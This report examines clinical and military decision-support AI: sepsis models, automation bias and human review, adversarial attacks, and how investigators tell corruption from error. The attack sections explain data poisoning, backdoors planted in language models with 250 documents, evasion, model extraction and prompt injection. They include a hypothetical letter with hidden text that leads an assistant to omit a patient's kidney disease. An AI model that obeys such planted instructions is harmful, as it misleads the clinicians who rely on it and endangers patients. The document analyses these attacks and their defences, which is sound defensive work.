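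Timing was also the problem in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The paper reports that the model caught 14.7 per cent of cases within six hours of an alert, but that calculation leaves out septic patients whose alerts fell outside the window. Of all 5,433 patients with sepsis, the model caught 550, or 10 per cent, within the window.

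#### Version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, uses a clinical definition of sepsis as its target, and can be retrained by each hospital on local records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and the results of testing the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The table compares both sets of results with those of Dutta and colleagues.

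| Study | Version | AUC per stay | AUC per prediction | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Locally tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Locally trained | 0.89 | 0.84 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Standard | 0.86 | 0.62 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better. The old one had an AUC per stay of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four health systems. The new version still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. This suggests that it depends much less on clinicians' suspicions.

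The results are less encouraging when each prediction is judged separately. Studies that evaluate the model once per hospital stay typically compare the patient's highest score with whether the patient developed sepsis. But a nurse has to respond to each alert as it appears, without knowing which score will be the highest. Tuttle and colleagues found 24 false alerts for each true one when they checked every prediction against whether sepsis developed within the next eight hours. Their AUC of 0.62 is an average of values for each hour after admission, so it does not reward the model for predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common. They also used the standard version of the model. Both differences may help explain why the other two studies found higher AUCs.

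Easy cases can raise the AUC too. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68 per cent of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a warning is most useful, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

The new version also behaves differently from one hospital to another. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, it needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At Michigan, 30 per cent of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available, and the model gives no reliable score without one. Wong and colleagues left these patients out of their 2026 results, including the 60 per cent figure.

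The three studies don't show whether version 2 saves lives. In two of them clinicians didn't see the scores, and the third didn't assess version 2's effect on deaths.

### Alarm fatigue and disuse

False alarms are a common reason people stop using automation, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). At Michigan's rate of 12 true alerts in 100, a nurse who answered ten unrelated alerts would have a 28 per cent chance of finding no sepsis. After a few days like that, the nurse may think it sensible to leave the next alert until later. If staff answer only half the alerts, a tool that flags 80 of every 100 septic patients can help about 40 of them. Staff also tend to keep neglecting alerts, because those who no longer check them don't find out when they become more accurate.

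Distrust and neglect need different remedies. A nurse who doubts the tool might change her mind after seeing how often it was right last month. A nurse who trusts the tool but is too busy with twelve patients to respond needs fewer alerts or a colleague to answer them.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues (2026) found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts, and they recommend it. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early alert that counts as false, and the mute then hides the later, timely one. Hospitals that mute alerts should therefore measure how many timely warnings they lose.

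Ignoring a good alert can harm patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reviews a study of another sepsis tool, TREWS, with more than 590,000 patient encounters. The hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. The comparison wasn't randomised, so staff may have acted faster on patients who were easier to save.

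### Misunderstanding and input errors

Some users follow the advice but misread it. Scores from version 2 of the Epic model run from 0 to 100 but aren't percentage risks, as Dutta and colleagues point out. A doctor who moves from Michigan to Emory could also wrongly treat a score of 20 as equally worrying at both. Each hospital could avoid this by showing how many of its own patients with similar scores had sepsis.

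Users can also cause bad advice by leaving out information. For example, a doctor who asks a language model about a treatment but forgets to mention that the patient is pregnant may get an answer that is correct for the question as asked but dangerous for the patient. The software could ask about pregnancy before it recommends a drug, but each extra question takes time, and busy users may click through without reading.

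### Why rare errors cause overreliance

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system didn't flag it. Errors of omission are especially likely when users regard the tool as a safety net, because they take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

A more accurate tool can make both errors more likely. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong and a proper check takes five minutes, a doctor would spend nearly 17 hours checking, on average, to find each error. Few hospitals would allow the time. The doctor may not learn from experience that the tool makes mistakes either, because a tool that is wrong 1 per cent of the time still has a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 cases in a row right.

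Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built this kind of trust in an experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

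People may defer to any confident adviser, human or machine. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians human-written advice but labelled some of it as AI-generated. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label.

### Recent trials of wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

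The doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some altered ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20). These averages include the three cases in which both groups got the same advice. If the whole loss came from the altered cases, the drop there was about 28 points. The trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none, because it had no group without AI, or whether the course helped, because everyone took it.

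In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician treated three patients unaided and then six with an AI model's predictions. For the conditions that the model tended to get wrong, 62 per cent of treatment decisions were correct without its predictions and 50 per cent were correct with them. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the drop.

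When a prediction was wrong, a second group saw only a message that the model deferred to them. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians left significantly more conditions untreated than they had unaided. Perhaps they took the message as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system wouldn't have them, so it would probably hide some correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

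Trials like these contain far more errors than a good tool would make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without a model whose errors occurred naturally. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 per cent. The pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those 120, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the model. In only 12 readings did they go from right to wrong by adopting the model's error. Overall, diagnoses improved with the model more often than they got worse.

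The trial therefore supports using the model, but it is weak evidence that pathologists can safeguard against its errors. They avoided the model's mistake in only 27 of 120 readings. Without the model, at most 39 of the 120 could have been correct (these 27 plus the 12 that changed), so the pathologists lost at least 31 per cent of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. The harm was small mainly because the model was seldom wrong.

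#### Do explanations and training help?

Showing users why a system made a recommendation doesn't always help them spot a bad one, and can even increase their trust in wrong advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports that in an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians became less accurate when a model was systematically biased, and standard explanations didn't prevent this. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations seem to help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A summary that links to the patient's test result meets this condition, while a coloured patch on a scan may not, because the doctor still has to interpret the scan.

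The evidence that professional training reduces automation bias is somewhat stronger than the evidence for short courses on AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compares radiology trainees at two levels in a randomised simulation of breast imaging. The higher-level trainees had about one-tenth the odds of automation bias. The study had only 20 trainees, so the size of this effect is very uncertain, and the mammogram study found a smaller gap between experience levels.

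Another approach is to make people decide before they see the recommendation. This "cognitive forcing" reduces overreliance but makes the software less pleasant to use. It also can't help when the person and the software make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the error. Time pressure weakened this effect.

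### Does a human reviewer make the system safe?

Regulators often treat human review as a safeguard. The World Health Organization's principles leave the final decision with humans, and the EU's AI Act makes continuing human oversight a condition of deploying diagnostic AI, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) explains. This is reasonable because a doctor can notice that a patient looks confused, find out what the patient wants and take responsibility for the choice.

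Reviewers do catch some errors. In a trial of AMIE, a medical language model, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists who used the model usually spotted the fabrications and made fewer errors overall. Many of the fabrications were mild and easy to check, such as a feature that the scan report didn't mention.

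But catching errors is only half of what determines whether review helps, because reviewers also overrule correct advice. Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and spoil a share *s* of the right ones. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

If the software is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and reviewers correct half of its errors, review does net harm once they wrongly change more than 12.5 per cent of its correct recommendations. If the software is wrong in 2.3 per cent of cases, like the lung model, the limit falls to about 1.2 per cent. Review therefore becomes harder to justify by accuracy alone as the software improves. This may be why doctors with AI don't reliably outperform AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved doctors'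 diagnoses, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but neither arrangement was clearly better than AI alone.

The inequality weights all errors equally, although some do far more harm than others. Using it also requires knowing *c* and *s*, and few hospitals have measured either.

Review works best when the reviewer could do the task unaided and has evidence that the software didn't supply. The pathologists rarely corrected the lung model on cases they found hard themselves. A pharmacist who looks up a dose in a reference book is a much stronger check than one who asks whether the dose seems reasonable. The reviewer also needs enough time and the authority to refuse. A ship's crew with ten seconds to approve a laser shot has little time to review it, so the check has to happen earlier, when officers decide which kinds of target the software may recommend.

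Skill can also fade. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a study in which endoscopists became worse at finding abnormalities unaided after routinely using AI. A hospital that relies on review could regularly give its staff cases without the software to see whether they can still do the task, and include known errors in practice sessions to estimate *c*. That estimate would probably be too high, since people check more carefully when they know someone has planted mistakes.

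## How can an adversary corrupt the system?

Nagy and Miller list four ways an adversary can make a decision aid fail: controlling it, corrupting its outcomes, jamming it or shutting it down, and gaining access to its information. The bad advice may look like the result of poor data or careless design, but the adversary can choose when it appears. Suppose an aid that ranks drones is wrong about 1 per cent of swarms in testing. An enemy who learns which swarms it misjudges can send only those, and the aid may then be wrong nearly every time. An error rate measured on random cases is therefore a poor guide to performance under attack.

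### Four modes and three security properties

Security engineers commonly sort attacks by whether they break a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines these properties for learned systems. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the data, algorithm and model. Integrity means that only they can modify the system, and availability means that they can reach it when they need it. Pai criticised this Microsoft catalogue for mixing failures with their causes.

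*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) presents the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 100-2. The taxonomy uses the same three properties but calls confidentiality "privacy". The table shows approximately how it corresponds to the Navy's four modes.

| Navy's attack mode | Property broken | Attack classes in NIST's taxonomy |
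|---|---|---|
| Adversary controls the system | Integrity, and often the other two | Model poisoning; hijacking a language-model agent through prompt injection |
| Adversary corrupts the system and its outcomes | Integrity | Data poisoning; model poisoning; evasion; prompt injection |
| Adversary jams the system or shuts it down | Availability | Energy-latency attacks; poisoning that makes the model useless; prompt injection |
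| Adversary gains access to its information | Confidentiality | Model extraction; data reconstruction; membership inference; property inference; prompt extraction |

#### Control

An intruder with an administrator's rights can alter a decision aid's rankings, read the ship's plans and switch the software off. NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves most such intrusions to ordinary cybersecurity, so a navy that relied on it alone would miss threats such as stolen passwords. Attempts at ordinary intrusion are frequent. Johnson mentions a car company that put a fake vehicle control unit online and recorded 25,000 attempts to breach it in under three days, although the figure does not show how many attacks succeed on real systems.

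The crew still decides whether to accept the advice, so an intruder who made the aid rank a hospital ship as the top threat would probably reveal the attack. A smaller change, such as moving an armed drone from first place to third, might go unnoticed.

#### Denial of service

In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that make the model do far more computation than usual. This requires only the ability to submit queries. If an aid that normally answers in one second takes twenty, it is useless to a crew with ten seconds to decide. Because the software is still running, the attack is harder to notice than a blank screen, which would prompt the crew to switch to manual methods.

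An attacker can also disable part of a system. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which text hidden in a document stopped a language model from using its search tool. The user would still get an answer, but one based on less evidence.

#### Disclosure

Some attacks reveal information about a model's training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Models usually fit the records they trained on better than new ones. An attacker who already has someone's record can therefore submit it and compare the prediction with the known outcome, such as the length of a hospital stay. An unusually small error suggests that the record was in the training set. If the training set included only patients with a rare disease, membership reveals that the person has that disease.

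Other attacks copy the model. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers recreated a credit-risk model on a commercial service in under ten minutes, using 1,150 queries. An enemy with even a rough copy of the drone-ranking model could try thousands of formations on it, find one in which an armed drone ranks low, and fly that formation. Disclosure can therefore enable corruption, although they are separate modes in the Navy's taxonomy.

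Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much an attacker can learn about any one record, protects against membership inference but not against copying the model. Limiting the number of queries makes copying harder, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around these limits.

NIST's taxonomy also includes misuse, in which someone gets past a generative model's restrictions to obtain forbidden output. If that person is the system's own operator, this would count as intentional misuse in the Navy's taxonomy.

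### Where an attacker gets in

| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples or their labels | The ability to add or edit records, or to publish pages that a developer will collect |
| Model files and supply chain | The model's fitted numbers, or its code | Control over a supplier, a download or a shared software library |
| Retrieval sources | Documents that the software fetches to answer a question | The ability to edit or publish one of those documents |
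| Live inputs | A reading, image or radar track | Influence over the sensor, its data or the object it observes |
| Outputs and interface | The recommendation on its way to the user | Entry to the network or the display software |

An adversary often doesn't need to break in. Siva Kumar and colleagues list eleven kinds of attack and judge that seven, including poisoning and evasion, involve no unauthorised access in the traditional sense. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned partly from its conversations on Twitter, so any Twitter user could help corrupt it.

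The last row of the table describes ordinary tampering, which is easy to overlook in a field that concentrates on models. If an intruder changes only what the screen shows, then the training data, the model and the sensor readings are all still correct, so the model would pass every test. An engineer could find the fault by comparing the model's logged output with what the crew saw, unless the intruder could also edit the log.

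### Poisoning

Data poisoning changes what a model learns. Suppose a navy has 40 records of a rare type of drone, which was armed in 30 of them. A model trained on these records would estimate about a 75 per cent chance that such a drone is armed. If an adversary adds 60 false records of unarmed drones, the estimate drops to 30 per cent. For a common type with 4,000 records, the same 60 false records would only lower the estimate from 75 to 74 per cent. Rare cases are therefore the easiest to poison, and ordinary tests check them least well.

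An attacker may poison training data to make the model worse at everything, but ordinary testing is likely to catch this. ExecutiveGov, a trade site, cites research in which poisoning 3 per cent of the training data lowered accuracy by 11 per cent, and an evaluator should notice a drop of that size. Targeted poisoning affects only a few chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger is present, such as a small pattern in an image. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so a test set that lacks it won't expose the backdoor. The attacker usually has to place the trigger in the training data and later in a live input.

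Checking labels doesn't always reveal poisoned training data. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples but has no control over their labels. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the altered records might agree with every label.

#### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tests how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of poisoned documents, which linked a trigger word to gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

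The larger models had trained on more clean text, so the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, about 22 times less. If the attack's success had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 poisoned documents.

Checking a random sample of the data is therefore unlikely to reveal the poisoned documents. If they are of average length, there are about 1.6 of them per million documents in the largest training set. A reviewer who read 100,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 15 per cent chance of finding at least one.

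The largest model in these experiments was much smaller than today's leading ones, so the results don't establish ExecutiveGov's claim that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size". The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas an attacker who posts 250 pages online can't be sure that a developer will collect them or that they will get through the developer's filters. A doctor who received gibberish would know that something was wrong, so a backdoor that changed a dose would be much more dangerous. The experiments show that a small, fixed number of documents can plant a simple behaviour, but not whether the same number could plant a plausible medical error.

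#### Poisoned doses

Siva Kumar and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers attacked a model that uses information such as demographics to predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Malicious samples, introduced at a rate of 8 per cent, changed the dose by about 75 per cent for half of the patients. For someone who should take 4 mg a day, that would mean either 1 mg, which leaves the patient at risk of a clot, or 7 mg, which could cause serious bleeding.

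This was a laboratory demonstration, and no patient took the altered dose. Doctors adjust warfarin using regular blood tests, which might have exposed the mistake. Getting false records into 8 per cent of a medical data set would also be much harder than publishing web pages. But unlike the gibberish experiment, this one shows that poisoning can produce a wrong number that looks like an ordinary recommendation.

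#### Poisoned models

Hospitals usually adapt a supplier's language model instead of training one from scratch, and an attacker may have tampered with the model before the hospital receives it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and additional safety training, so a hospital can't assume that training the model on its own records will remove a backdoor.

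A supplier can publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each file. If the hash of the hospital's copy matches, nobody has altered the file since the supplier released it. The hash offers no protection against a backdoor that was already in the file when the supplier computed the hash. Researchers are trying to find backdoors by studying the inside of a model, but for now Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting the damage its output can do. In decision support, this means checking important advice against something the supplier doesn't control.

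### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the model stays the same and the attacker changes the input. The change may be too small for a person to notice. Suppose that software scores an image with 10,000 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other pixel by 0.01. The score rises by

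10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

Small pixel changes that all move the score in the same direction could easily push the image over a decision threshold, even if no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent of its range. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because most of the increases and decreases would cancel out. Neural networks are more complicated, but many small changes can add up in them too. A model may therefore do well on noisy images and still be easy for an adversary to manipulate.

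This example is a white-box attack because the attacker knows the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers. Some attacks transfer between models, so the attacker may also be able to develop an attack on another model and use it on the real one.

Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which added noise changed a model's reading of an X-ray from normal to abnormal. To do this in a hospital, an attacker would have to alter the image between the scanner and the software. An outsider with that much access might find it simpler to change the written report. The threat is more realistic when the person who supplies the image benefits from the wrong answer, such as a dishonest clinic that wants an insurer to pay for treatment.

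Military attackers also face practical obstacles. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examines attacks meant to hide objects from the US military's detection software. It finds many of them infeasible to design and deploy because they require too much knowledge of the system or impractical access to it. A pattern that hides a vehicle in a digital image must also work in rain, from different angles and after the enemy updates its software. A camouflage net requires no knowledge of the software and may also hide the vehicle from people.

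Their conclusion dates from 2022 and applies only to hiding objects, so it doesn't rule out other attacks, such as corrupting the training data. But it is a useful corrective to the academic literature, which by their account suggests that most of the Defense Department's AI systems are in constant danger.

Defenders can't simply add a detector for manipulated inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting these inputs is equivalent to classifying them correctly, which the defender has already failed to do. Making a model more robust to manipulated inputs can also lower its accuracy on ordinary ones. A hospital that faces few deliberate attacks might reasonably reject that tradeoff, while a navy might accept it.

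### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, with nothing separate to mark which parts are commands and which are data. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting text that reads like an instruction where the model will process it. The injection is direct if the attacker is the user, and indirect if the text is in something the software reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an e-mail.

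Indirect injection matters more for decision support because the victim is usually the user. In a hypothetical example, a hospital's assistant summarises a referral letter containing hidden text that instructs the model to leave out the patient's kidney disease. The doctor reads a fluent summary and prescribes a full dose of a drug that the patient's kidneys can't clear. The doctor's only mistake is relying on the summary. The attack doesn't change the model, so the next patient's summary will be correct once the hospital removes the letter.

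An attacker can also plant false content in the collection that a system searches. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which a single crafted document influenced a system's answers. This takes much less effort than the poisoning experiment, which used 250 documents, and it works as soon as the system retrieves the document, with no need for a new model to be trained. The attacker must still get the document into the collection, which is easy if the system searches the open web and harder if librarians approve every addition.

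#### How strong is the evidence?

Researchers have used indirect injection to make language models give incorrect summaries, hide particular sources and repeat information that the attacker chose. Any of these could mislead an intelligence analyst or a doctor, but the demonstrations that Vassilev and colleagues cite are proofs of concept. They show that the attacks can work, but not how often they would change a professional's decision.

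ExecutiveGov describes experiments on commercial products. In one, ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account, and in another, researchers took over a smart-home system. These are stronger evidence that attackers can reach real products, but the harm was disclosure or loss of control, and neither experiment measured whether an attack made a recommendation worse. To measure this, testers could give doctors the same cases with clean and altered documents and compare the treatments they choose. Testing the model alone would miss cases where a doctor notices the problem.

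#### Partial defences

Developers can filter suspicious text out of documents, mark outside material as untrusted, or train models to prioritize the developer's instructions. None of these methods is fully effective, and Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing applications on the assumption that some injections will succeed. One approach is to split the work between models with different permissions. The model that reads outside documents might have no access to patient records and pass on only a few fixed fields, such as a drug's name and dose.

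This limits leaks and unwanted actions better than it limits bad advice, because a dose field can hold a wrong dose as easily as a correct one. To catch a wrong dose, the hospital still needs to compare it with a reference that the attacker could not edit, such as the pharmacist's own.

### Attacks on the facts

An adversary may give the software false evidence instead of exploiting its weaknesses. A decoy tank, a forged cargo list or a false GPS signal can mislead people as well as software. One way to tell the two kinds of attack apart is to ask whether a competent analyst with the same material would have reached the same conclusion. A crew would ignore the X-ray-style noise on a radar image but might fire at a good decoy.

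The two kinds of attack need different defences. Making a model robust to small changes in an image won't help if the image shows a convincing wooden tank. Adding a second model won't help either, because it would be working from the same image. The defender needs another source of information, such as a heat sensor to check whether the engine is warm.

Combining many sources makes a decision aid safer only if the sources are independent. Suppose analysts think there is a 1 per cent chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts. They then receive three reports, each five times as likely to appear if the suspicion is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the odds rise from 1:99 to 125:99, or a probability of 56 per cent. If all three repeat one document, they should count as one report, and the probability is about 5 per cent. An adversary who forges one document and has several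 websites repeat it could therefore make a weak suspicion look probable to any software that treats the copies as separate evidence.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* notes that militaries have a reason to combine their own intelligence with commercial and public information, because more data generally makes their systems more effective. Doing so also exposes them to sources they don't control. The article reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open-source data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article presents this as a danger of combining sources, not as the result of an attack, so it is evidence of how close a mistaken conclusion can come to causing military action, whatever the source of the mistake.

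Attempts to plant false information in public sources are better documented. ExecutiveGov cites research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Follow-up research found that popular chatbots cited domains associated with the network. This happened outside the laboratory, but a citation doesn't establish that the chatbot endorsed the claim or that anyone acted on it. The same false article can also serve in both kinds of attack, since it is poisoning if it enters a model's training data and a forged source if the software retrieves it to answer a question.

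*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) concludes that military AI doesn't create new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. This is persuasive for decoys and forgeries, which long predate AI, but less so for backdoors and prompt injection. A backdoored model can pass every ordinary test, and hidden text in a document can change an AI-generated summary without deceiving anyone who reads the original. Officers trained to spot enemy deception would not necessarily find either.

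### Lost trust and escalation

People's reaction to discovering a corrupted recommendation may do more damage than the recommendation itself. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study commissioned by the British foreign ministry, examines how attacks on AI in the military and critical infrastructure could affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. It argues that research on AI and strategic stability has concentrated on systems that work and paid little attention to what happens when an adversary disrupts them.

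Loss of trust is the easiest of these effects to see in a decision aid. Suppose 20 ships use the same drone-ranking model, and one crew discovers that an enemy poisoned it. The other 19 crews have reason to doubt their copies, and nobody knows which of last month's recommendations were sound. If they all switch the aid off, the enemy has disabled it across the fleet by corrupting one training set. A false rumour of poisoning might have the same effect. The fleet would recover faster if it kept an older version of the model and a set of test cases that never left a secure computer, but those tests could miss a backdoor.

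Credibility depends on what an opponent believes. An earlier RAND paper on AI and deterrence argues that the perceived potential of a capability matters, whether or not the capability exists. A country that relies on AI to detect an attack may deter its rivals less if they think they can blind or mislead the AI. Its leaders may also feel less secure, and so more inclined to act early.

Advice that overstates urgency can lead to escalation. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting, and that military AI may shorten the time for decisions, raising the risk of miscalculation. These risks exist without an adversary, but an adversary could exploit them. If false radar tracks made a decision aid report an incoming strike, a commander with five minutes to respond could have no time to check another sensor. An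 attacker that meant only to confuse one ship's defences could then provoke a strike on its own territory.

Uncertainty about who was responsible makes this worse. A commander who suspects tampering might blame the country the ship is facing, although a third country could have planted the data to start a fight between them, or the fault could be an accident. These scenarios are speculative, and there is no record of a war that began with a poisoned decision aid from which to estimate the risk. A government can still reduce the risk at little expense by requiring that no irreversible decision rest on one system's advice, and by keeping a line open to the other side to ask whether an attack is real.

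## How can investigators tell corruption from error and find the cause?

A training algorithm receives records and labels, but no information about why a label is wrong. If 60 false records of unarmed drones enter a navy's training data, the resulting model is the same whether an enemy planted them or a clerk copied the wrong column. Testing the model can reveal the error, but investigators need other evidence, such as a log of who added the records and when, to determine whether it was deliberate.

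The pattern of errors can hint at the cause. Errors that all concern one country's drones look suspicious, because an enemy would want its own drones underrated. But careless errors cluster too, because one clerk may have entered all the records for that country. A skilled attacker could also scatter a few errors among other drones to make the damage look accidental.

Some cases fall between corruption and error. A technician who marks unread scans as normal to go home early has falsified the data on purpose, but without wanting the system to fail. Investigators therefore do better to establish what changed and who changed it before asking why.

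### A sequence of checks

The order in which investigators work matters because evidence can disappear. Restarting a computer clears its memory, and an update may overwrite the model that gave the bad advice.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve logs and versions | What the system received, produced and displayed | Whether an intruder edited the logs first |
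| 2. Reproduce the output | Whether the saved model and input account for the advice | Why the model or the input is wrong |
| 3. Compare inputs with an independent source | Whether the readings or documents were true | Whether a false one was an accident or a deception |
| 4. Verify provenance and file integrity | Who supplied each record, and whether a file changed later | Whether the supplier was honest |
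| 5. Test an earlier model | Whether the fault arrived with an update | Whether the earlier model had a different fault |
| 6. Examine the human decision | What the user saw, knew and had time to do | Why the advice was wrong |

Without the first check, investigators may not know whether AI was involved. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, looked into a strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of 85 strikes that an official had said were targeted using AI.

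A sepsis model's output is easy to reproduce because the model normally gives the same score for the same readings. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so investigators have to ask it many times. Even then, an error that occurs in 2 per cent of answers has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in 50 attempts.

A failed integrity check shows that a file changed, but an interrupted download can cause that as easily as an intruder can. The type of damage may help investigators tell which happened. An interrupted download usually leaves a file that is too short or has missing blocks, while someone who edits a file to mislead a model needs it to load properly. A complete, readable file with 60 extra records is therefore more suspicious than one that stops halfway through.

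If an earlier model gives the right answer, investigators can search the changes made since then. Suppose developers added 16 batches of data and one of them caused the fault. Investigators retrain the model with half of the batches, see whether the error returns, and keep halving the suspect group. They will find the batch in four rounds if it causes the error by itself.

The last check is prone to hindsight bias, because a warning seems obvious to anyone who knows what happened. Investigators can give the same screens, documents and time limit to other officers who don't know the outcome. If eight out of ten make the same choice, replacing the original officer is unlikely to prevent the next accident.

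### How much an anomaly proves

Suppose a navy uses an AI aid to rank drones by threat, and attacks affect the aid in 1 per cent of weeks. An anomaly, such as a sudden rise in the number of drones ranked as harmless, appears in 60 per cent of weeks with an attack and 5 per cent of the others. A provenance failure, meaning that the navy can't trace some of the aid's data to a known supplier, occurs in 40 per cent of weeks with an attack and 2 per cent of the others, whether or not there is an anomaly. Over 10,000 weeks, the expected numbers are as follows.

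| | Attacked | Not attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Weeks with an anomaly | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| Weeks with an anomaly and a provenance failure | 24 | 10 | 71% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 99. An anomaly is 12 times as likely in a week with an attack as in one without (60 ÷ 5), so it raises the odds to 12 to 99, or a probability of 11 per cent. The provenance failure is 20 times as likely (40 ÷ 2), so it raises the odds further to 240 to 99, or 71 per cent.

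An anomaly alone is weak evidence of an attack because attacks are rare, just as most sepsis alarms are false on a ward where sepsis is rare. An 11 per cent chance of attack may still justify disconnecting the aid for a day and ranking drones by hand, but it wouldn't justify accusing anyone. Even a 71 per cent chance leaves a 29 per cent chance that there was no attack.

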